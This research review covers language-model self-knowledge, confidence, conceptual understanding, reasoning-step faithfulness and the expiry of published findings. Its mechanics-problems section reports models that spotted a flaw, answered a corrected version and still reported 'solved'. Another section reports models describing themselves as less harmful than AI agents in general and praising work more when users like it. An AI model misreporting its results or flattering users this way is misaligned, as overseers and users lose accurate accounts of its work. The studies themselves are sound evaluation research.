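Agreement between repeated answers is an imperfect measure of a model's uncertainty. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and collected three extra answers to each. In six of the models' 17 errors, all three extra answers repeated the wrong answer. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790.

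Three extra answers allow only a few levels of agreement, and 17 errors is a tiny sample. But if stated confidence can contain information that agreement misses, a gap between the two doesn't prove the stated confidence is unfaithful.

### Shared difficulty and knowledge of oneself

A model's reported confidence can seem to reflect its own limits when it only reflects how hard a question is in general. Almost any model is more likely to name the capital of France correctly than the mayor of a small French town in 1950. A model can therefore sensibly report lower confidence about the mayor without using any information about itself in particular.

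In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the replies with how the models did.

Their analysis treats each yes or no as the result of comparing a hidden estimate of difficulty with a cut-off. If two models have the same estimates but one has a more lenient cut-off, that model will answer yes to every question the other does, and to some harder ones too. On SQuAD, a reading test from which the researchers had removed the passages, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the hidden estimates. The models differed mainly in their cut-offs.

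The remaining variation could be noise or self-knowledge, so Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. If model A predicts that it can answer a question, model B predicts that it can't, and both predictions reflect self-knowledge, A should do better on that question. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad maths problems.

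Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. Suppose B fails every question and always predicts that it will fail. Tau then depends only on whether A predicts success on the questions it gets right, and a general sense of difficulty is enough for that. When the researchers kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems.

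On MATH, the relationship came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. The reasoning models often solved the problem when asked only whether they could. Moran and Whiting exclude this because they define self-assessment as judging an ability without using it. Users can still get a reliable confidence estimate this way, though it may take as much computation as answering.

Yes/no answers also don't show how sure a model is, which limits what the study could detect. But the result was similar in a further comparison that used 20 replies per question from one or two typical models on each benchmark. In six of seven cases, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average judgement and 0.622 for the model's own replies.

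### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.73, compared with 0.04 before training. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the models stated their confidence in words before training, while afterwards a small added component read it from their internal activity.

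The researchers then asked what the models had learned to track. Besides accuracy, they calculated the consistency of each model's output,

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of its probabilities for the M options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy on that question is only 0.01.

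On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), so the model was highly confident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

This is probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered separate specialties. Models trained on arithmetic also switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency when they received science or medical questions. A question's distance from the training data had a correlation of 0.49 with this shift, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

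Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has seen the model's past results. The history model learned to report 60% in this way. Consistency tracking is closer to faithful confidence because it depends on how consistently the model answers the particular question. It also carried over to new subjects, although the training rewarded only accuracy. But like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

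This still doesn't show that a model has information about itself that is unavailable to others. Another model may be uncertain about the same questions, and its uncertainty would then predict the first model's errors just as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by having models predict whether their own and other models' answers were correct. Models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness, with or without further training.

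### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The best-known evidence for such an advantage, often called privileged self-knowledge, comes from testing whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than whether their answers are correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own short answers, such as the second letter of the next word it would write. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's (49.4% compared with 36.6%).

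They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without training it further to predict its own behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched that behaviour more often than the new one.

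Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then identifies the feature it was asked to predict. That would explain why the models they tested, which are now long out of date, failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when challenged (74.5% against 76.5%).

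*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This held in every family of models tested, including one that doesn't write out its reasoning. But an explanation can reveal a model's habits even if the model has no self-knowledge. For example, a model that gives a lot of weight to price will probably mention price when it explains a choice.

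Newer models did poorly on broader questions about their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The models predicted, for instance, how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each school subject. The table shows the average correlation with what the models actually did:

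| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |

Averaging several models' predictions removes some of the noise, so comparing against the last figure is unfair. The comparison with answers about AI agents in general is fairer, and there the difference of 0.04 could be due to chance. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that it reported less harmful behaviour than when asked about AI agents in general.

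These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. A model can silently work out one short answer, but not its behaviour across hundreds of conversations. Reporting confidence in a short factual answer is closer to the task on which Binder and colleagues found an advantage.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model will answer a question correctly. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on a model's own activity with probes trained on the activity of another model reading the same questions. Over all the questions, the probes trained on the model's own activity had no general advantage.

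Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any advantage a model's own activity has over the other model's in predicting its success. When the comparison was limited to questions that only one of the models got right, this advantage appeared on factual questions. There was still no advantage on maths, perhaps because the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem than on what a particular model remembers.

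The advantage was small. In a version of the test that added a larger model, it was at most 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the network's layers. Using only questions on which the models disagree also exaggerates the advantage. If the other model's activity indicates that it will answer correctly, its probe will wrongly predict success, because on these questions the model being predicted always fails when the other succeeds. This can happen only if the other model's activity contains private information about its own knowledge, so the result is still evidence that such information exists, though not that models use it when they state their confidence.

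Moran and Whiting found another sign that models leave information unused when assessing themselves. On three of six benchmarks, a simple program that counted features of a model's written reasoning, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the model's own yes/no judgements.

### Noticing a flaw and reporting success

A model can even state a flaw in a task clearly and then leave it out of its final report. In late September 2026, Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems (*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, 2026). Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one detail. In one pair, the load on a beam must lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that end 2.84 mm lower. The models had to end every reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

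Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject the flawed version in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 pointed out the flaw, but in 11 the model then corrected the problem, answered the corrected version and reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that read only the status would record the flawed version as solved.

Older models failed differently. Claude Sonnet 5 often made the relevant check but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which is a failure of reasoning rather than reporting.

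The choice of labels was part of the trouble, because "cannot solve" is an awkward description of a problem that the model has just corrected and solved. When Yang and Wang offered "flawed" instead, and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12 in a run with the original labels at about the same time. However, three of the four models retested solved fewer of the valid problems with the new form. The form may also have prompted models to look for flaws, so the improvement may not be due only to better reporting.

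Eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the same kind of beam, and AI raters, not engineers, judged whether the replies mentioned the flaw. Opus 5 was also inconsistent, rejecting 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs with the original labels. The rates are therefore uncertain, but the 11 replies still show that a final status can omit a doubt the model has already written down.

### What would show privileged self-knowledge

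Convincing evidence would be a model whose confidence predicts its own right and wrong answers better than any outside predictor with the same information about its past results. Several other explanations could produce a similar result:

| Explanation to rule out | Control |
|---|---|
| The question is hard for every model | Use questions on which models of similar accuracy differ |
| The model has learned its record in each subject | Train another model on the same record, and test both on new subjects |
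| The model describes AI in general | Ask the same question about a typical AI model |
| The model solves the problem before rating itself | Ask for the rating at once, with no written reasoning |
| The model repeats what it learned about an earlier version of itself | Change what it knows, and check whether its confidence follows |

None of these studies applied every control to stated confidence. A study could do so by teaching two copies of a model different sets of obscure facts, without telling either copy how well it had learned them. Both copies would then estimate their chances of answering questions on each set correctly. Since they began with the same knowledge and the same sense of difficulty, each should be more confident about the set it was taught. A stricter test would check whether a copy's confidence also identifies the facts it failed to learn, and does so better than the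 other copy can after training on a sample of the first one's results.

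## Evidence about how an answer was reached

A model can reach a right answer by understanding the subject or by matching patterns in its training data. To tell these apart, researchers check whether the model can use a concept it can explain, examine the steps it writes before answering, and study the computations inside it.

### Explaining a concept and using it

A pupil who can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognise one too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a few questions can catch the mistake. A model might misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, and could then pass the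 exam without understanding the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. When a model had defined the concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks on average. The models got about 28% of the judgements wrong. The published failure rate for these is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

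*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison. The post mistakenly halves the failure rates for writing and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled, but its objection is strong. The study's argument depends on what people would do, and Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of mistakes that they think no person would make. Some of the psychology questions may also lack a clear answer, since they used 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The result still shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use the concept.

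A stricter entry test, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition, predicted success only slightly better. However, success meant getting ten further questions right, a standard that, like pass^k, is hard to meet even for a model that is usually right.

A model that fails these tasks may have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or no stable idea at all. In a test to distinguish the two, each model wrote an example or a non-example, then separately judged whether the text fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But consistency didn't guarantee success, since DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time and failed about half of the editing tasks.

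In a broader version, models answered questions from MMLU, wrote related questions, answered those and marked their own answers. Claude, for instance, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. About 31% of the marks were incorrect. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model can also approve a wrong answer. But ordinary slips, such as miscounting generations, also raise the figure, so it is a lower bound on mistakes rather than on misunderstandings.

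Those models are all out of date. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar tests on ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers its own version. A model could answer the original question, rewrite it properly and still choose the wrong option.

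The more consistent models also tended to repeat more of the medical errors that doctors had confirmed in an earlier dataset, even after the researchers controlled for medical knowledge. This pattern held across models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict errors on that concept. With only ten models, the pattern could have many causes, including a tendency to agree. A model that approves whatever it reads will approve its own examples, and perhaps incomplete medical advice too. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from real consistency. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a model has mastered a concept, since it may be repeating a mistake, though a model that contradicts itself probably hasn't mastered it.

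Grid puzzles allow a similar test without definitions. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gives reasoning models several test grids for each rule, and reports that the models often apply a rule correctly to some grids but not to others. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, was 63.5% accurate.

### Knowing a fact and not using it

A model may also fail to use a fact it has learned. TrapQA, a benchmark from July 2026, tests for this with 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the last detail rules out Einstein. Two separate questions check whether the model has learned the relevant fact about each scientist.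 The researchers call these questions "probes", but they don't involve looking inside the model.

| Model | Errors on all pairs | Both facts known | Errors when both facts were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
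| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

With less reasoning, Claude made 61% of its errors on pairs where it had answered both fact questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the share of errors it made while knowing both facts is probably lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest errors, about 3%, but Gemini had helped to write the questions.

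No model got more than 3.4% wrong when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, and most made no errors. The models could therefore compare two people when given the facts. More reasoning also helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, perhaps because it let them write the facts down before choosing.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in the training data, such as the link between relativity and Einstein. They prove that the more common association will determine the answer, but the proof assumes that the question doesn't change how plausible the two candidates are relative to each other, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of the pairs, and every model did better on those pairs than on the others. The researchers suggest that narrower associations matter,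 such as the link between a person and an award, but they couldn't inspect the training data to check.

The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions, each containing the information needed to answer it. They resemble a well-known puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, although the usual advice for such a short distance is to walk. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

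### Grading the written steps

Reasoning models write out steps that can be examined along with the answer. Suppose a model solves the problem about Mina's pencils, 4 × 6 − 5, by writing "4 × 6 = 25" and "25 − 5 = 19". The answer is right, but both steps are wrong. A test that marks only answers would give full credit, although the model may have memorised the answer.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend that researchers' claims about a model's reasoning depend on how thoroughly they have tested its steps. At level 0, a study reports only whether answers are right. At level 1, it also publishes the steps but doesn't test them. At level 2, it checks each step, preferably with a program that can verify arithmetic, check a proof or repeat the model's tool calls. Where no such program exists, a language model can judge the steps, but its judgments are weaker evidence.

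They propose two scores for level 2. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps in a solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If one solution has four correct steps out of four and another has three out of four, the step validity rate is 87.5% and the verified solution rate is 50%. The two can differ greatly for long solutions, such as those to the Tower of Hanoi, because even when errors are rare, a long solution is likely to contain at least one.

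The step validity rate is also easy to inflate. Adding six obvious, true statements to the solution with three correct steps out of four would raise its score from 75% to 90%. The verified solution rate wouldn't change, because the mistake would still be there.

### Whether the steps produced the answer

The steps in a model's written reasoning may be correct and still have had no effect on its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers shortened the reasoning or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, the written explanation left out details of the prompt that had influenced the answer. One reply is that such omissions don't make the written steps irrelevant, because a hint in the prompt can affect the steps without appearing in them, and the steps can then affect the answer.

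A model's answer can also contradict correct information in its written reasoning. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models had to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. In 78 cases, two reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. In some of these cases, the model accepted the definition even though its written reasoning mentioned the problem. The researchers chose the 78 cases because the reasoning models had failed, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

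Written steps are likely to matter on long problems because a model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps of computation for each token. Writing down a partial result lets it continue from there. On short problems like Mina's, however, the model may have the answer before it writes the first step.

The most direct test is to change a step in the model's written reasoning. If the model has written "4 × 6 = 24", the tester replaces 24 with 26 and lets the model continue. If the model relies on that step, its final answer should change to match. Nwadike and colleagues define the intervention faithfulness rate as the share of such changes that have the expected effect. Faithfulness here concerns the steps, not the model's confidence. A low rate is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the changed step, or it may have read the step, noticed that 4 × 6 isn't 26 and corrected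 the error.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend adding this test to level 2 but do not require it, so a study could reach their highest level without showing that the steps influenced any answer. The test seems essential for a claim about how a model reached its answers.

They also suggest measuring accuracy at several limits on the number of steps, since a model that searches for an answer should need more steps on harder problems. On its own, the average of these accuracies would favour a model that had memorised the answers, because such a model needs no steps. Their advice to benchmark designers, which helps with this problem, is to provide a program that generates new questions, a program that checks the steps, and a standard format for writing the steps.

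### How a model adds two numbers

Addition is a useful case for looking inside a model because more than one method gives the right answer. Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9, which makes the answer 95.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Each heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as a sum within a certain range, and makes the matching answers more likely. No rule determines the answer alone, but together they usually make the right answer the most likely.

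In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that it ends in 5, the two together give 95 without a separate step for carrying.

These accounts are compatible, because each path could consist of many narrow rules. Anthropic's account adds a structure that explains how the rules could work together on a sum the model has never seen.

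When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way. A model may well use the schoolbook method when it writes out the columns before answering, because it can then read and depend on the digits it carried.

Mistakes alone might not reveal the method. If the correct sum is 95, an answer of 85 could come from a rough estimate that is ten too low or from forgetting to carry the 1. Researchers therefore change a component inside the model and see how the answer changes. If the component supplies the last digit, switching it off should leave the sum about the right size but make the last digit wrong. Making it respond as if the second number ended in 8 instead of 9 should change the answer from 95 to 94. If the component is active during addition but has no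 effect on the result, neither change should alter the answer.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the pattern does in normal use, when it never gets that strong. Switching a component off can instead understate its importance, because other components may compensate.

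Tracing also takes a lot of manual labelling and works only for some prompts, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and newer ones may do addition differently.

### What would count as understanding

Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku understands addition depends partly on what "understands" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the time in a table of measurements. The other calculates

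d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a particular test, the table gets 83% right and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

Some researchers hold that understanding is reliable performance across variations. On this view, the table's higher score isn't enough to show understanding, because the table fails for any time it doesn't list. A table with entries for two and three seconds has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres. Tests that change the numbers, state new rules or ask a model to use a concept it has defined directly measure understanding in this sense. It is hard to decide how much variation to require. The formula works well for a stone but badly for a feather, so perhaps it captures only how heavy objects fall.

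Others hold that understanding needs a compact internal model of the subject. A big enough table of times and distances could cover every time anyone asks about and still not contain the relation between time and distance. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands something if its internal model tracks real regularities, is reliably connected to the thing itself and supports good predictions. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" because it does little to unify different facts under common principles. Claude's two paths for addition could be an example of fractured understanding.

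Evidence for this view has to come from inside the model. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, could suggest legal moves even in games that began with an opening left out of its training data. Beckmann and Queloz explain that researchers could read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When researchers altered this internal record of the board, the model's moves changed to fit the new position, so the model was using it. By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

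A change during training can also be evidence of a compact model. Some networks memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start to do well on new ones. Researchers call this grokking. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as expected if a general rule is replacing a list of cases.

A third view is that the question is badly posed for machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys arguments that human reasoning depends on having a body and taking part in social life. It also reports van Rooij and Guest's warning that AI systems are "decoys", because people can mistake success at particular tasks for human-like thought. If understanding requires a body by definition, no test score can show that a language model understands.

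The weaker claim that learning from text leaves gaps in what a model can do is testable. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Anyone looking at the bag should know that it contains popcorn, but GPT-3.5 could miss this. In a later study of such puzzles, many of the models' errors disappeared when the text spelled out what a person could see. The errors were therefore often about what transparency lets a person see, rather than about other people's beliefs.

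Several authors still ask whether language models understand, but reject a simple yes or no answer. Keller and Eisenmann argue that understanding comes in degrees, so one failure doesn't prove that it is absent. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits models with functional understanding in limited areas, but not with human-like experience. Chen and colleagues ask anyone making a claim about understanding to specify the system, the subject and the meaning of "understand". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answering at once is a different system from the same model with a calculator.

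People who can define a concept can usually also apply it and recognise their own examples of it, which is why the word "understanding" covers all three. DeepSeek-R1 was good at defining concepts and recognising its own examples but much worse at editing other examples to fit. If newer models show similar gaps, there will be a stronger case that "does it understand?" is a badly posed question, and reporting each ability separately will be more informative than a single verdict. If the gaps close, the word will be about as useful for models as it is for people.

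## Repeated tests on newer models and on public chatbots

Many known weaknesses of language models were found in models that hardly anyone still uses. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings to see which weaknesses remain. They used 20 models, large and small, that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

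In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou later sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a reference.

### When a finding counts as expired

Each original paper reports an effect, such as a share of fake citations or a gap in accuracy between two kinds of question. Queen and Zou measured the same effect in the newer models and fitted a trend line to show how it changed with release date. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original:

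e = effect on the trend line / effect in the original paper.

If e is 1, the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and if e is 0, it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired when e is 0.2 or less. Suppose the models in a paper were 50 percentage points less accurate at sums in base 9 than at ordinary sums. If the gap on the trend line is now 8 points, e is 8/50, or 0.16, and the finding has expired.

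| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other bases, inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing at two-step factual questions, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Uneven random numbers, AI judges favouring their own writing |

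An expired finding may still describe a real problem. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, a finding that started at 55% would expire at a fifth of that, 11%, when one citation in nine was still invented. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, describes the best models as at or near zero. A finding can also expire because the effect reverses. Earlier models preferred abstracts written by AI, and the trend now runs the other way, which is still a bias.

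A Russian press report, Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), gives an average lifespan of about 16 months, but also says that about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication. The 16 months must be the average for findings that did expire, because the typical finding lasts more than two years. Turner therefore overstates the result in writing that most of the claims stop being true after a few months.

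Even for those, the dates are approximate. The oldest model in the study came out in July 2024, so if a weakness described in 2023 had already disappeared by then, the results can't show exactly when.

### Reasoning, generalisation and uncertainty

Five of the nine findings about reasoning have expired, compared with 17 of the other 41. With so few findings, that difference could easily be due to chance.

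Models used to fail at counting letters and at arithmetic in unusual bases, which were standard examples of failure when a familiar task changes slightly. Newer models have largely overcome both problems, and they are much better at finding a fact in the middle of a long text. Some failures to combine or rearrange knowledge have lessened but remain. In the "reversal curse", a model can name an actor's mother but can't name the actor when asked who her son is. Models also still have some trouble with two-step questions, such as which river runs through a novelist's birthplace.

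Results on self-assessment are mixed. Newer models rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, so the earlier finding that models do this no longer holds. However, their praise for a piece of work depends even more than before on whether the user says they like it. Models still invent facts in specialist fields, but less often.

The finding on random numbers is the most relevant to uncertainty. If many people ask a model for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up about 10% of the time. A model that gives the token "7" a probability of 80% will say 7 in four conversations out of five, even if it can explain that every number should be equally likely. This unevenness is greater in newer models. One possible cause is post-training, which mostly rewards a model for settling on one good answer. A model that can run code can easily avoid the problem by using a short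 program to draw the number.

It may matter more for testers who measure confidence by asking the same question repeatedly, because a model may keep choosing one answer when ten are equally good.

### Better ability or practice on the examples

Queen and Zou used the same setups as the original papers, and those papers are widely cited. Developers may have trained newer models on the published questions, or on thousands of similar ones, so a failure could disappear without much improvement in the underlying ability. The rise in ARC-AGI scores may have the same explanation.

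Release dates can help show whether models improved because they learned from a paper's examples. A model that came out before the paper can't have done so, so if an effect was already shrinking among such models, something else was responsible. Gubailovsky reports that models stopped reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic six weeks after a paper described the problem. That is probably too soon for a developer to have trained a model on the paper.

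For the other findings, testers need new variants of the tasks. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, use natural variations of simple problems to look for failures to generalise. A follow-up to Queen and Zou's study could use one variant close to the original task and another further from it. For arithmetic in base 9, the close variant would be new base-9 sums. The further one might replace the digits with nine invented symbols and explain their order in the prompt.

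| Published sums | New sums in base 9 | Sums with invented symbols | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model memorised the examples |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model practised this kind of sum |
| Right | Right | Right | The model can apply the method more generally |

Running an older model on both the published questions and the new variants helps check that the two sets are about equally hard. Suppose an older model gets 40% of the published questions and 38% of the variants right, and a newer model gets 95% and 60%. The improvement is 55 points on the published questions but only 22 on the variants, so about 40% of the gain carries over to the variants. The rest probably comes from familiarity with the published questions.

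As with the ARC-AGI games, practice can also produce a useful skill, but a model that has practised counting letters isn't necessarily better at unfamiliar tasks.

### Models that still fail

A trend line can hide a model that still has the original weakness. If ten models are released at about the same time, and nine show no effect while the tenth shows the full effect, their average e is 0.1 and the finding has expired. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an effect can remain strong in individual models after a finding expires, and some models still invent citations. Someone choosing a small, cheap model should therefore look up that model's own result rather than the overall verdict.

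The choice of findings to retest also matters. Widely cited failures attract developers' attention, so they may disappear faster than obscure ones. A published effect may also have been unusually large by chance, in which case it would shrink even in a repeat of the experiment on the original model.

Researchers often cannot repeat a test on the original model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models in the study were no longer available by 17 August 2026. One of the ten was Gemma 3 12B, but researchers can still run it on their own computers because its weights are public. For the same reason, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), which covers 5,242 papers, treats open-weight models as having no retirement date.

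### New papers about old models

Slow publication makes the problem worse, because many findings are about models that are already outdated when the findings appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that tested language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results came out. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested a model at least a year old. The median age fell from 557 days in 2025 to 531 in 2026, but the minimum age among the tenth of publications with the oldest models rose from 996 to 1,295 days.

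Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper, which reports that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The paper states this limitation, but a reader who sees only the main claim will not know about it.

The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) announces research on seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and describes their weaknesses as "intrinsic limitations". This description is hard to reconcile with Queen and Zou's finding that newer models have largely stopped giving up correct answers under pressure. The two tests may differ in how long or how skilfully the user argues, but results from three old families of models can't show that a limitation is intrinsic.

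Long delays are avoidable. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, includes a preprint on finance exams whose newest model was only about 21 days old. Another study took about eight months to go from testing to publication. Turner advises releasing results before peer review, which makes sense for claims about current models if researchers also publish their prompts and the exact model versions.

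### Full Fact's daily questions

Newer models can still give poor answers in the products that people use. For ten weeks, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

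- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence
- transparency: whether the chatbot expresses uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion
- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when it may not be
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across wordings
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

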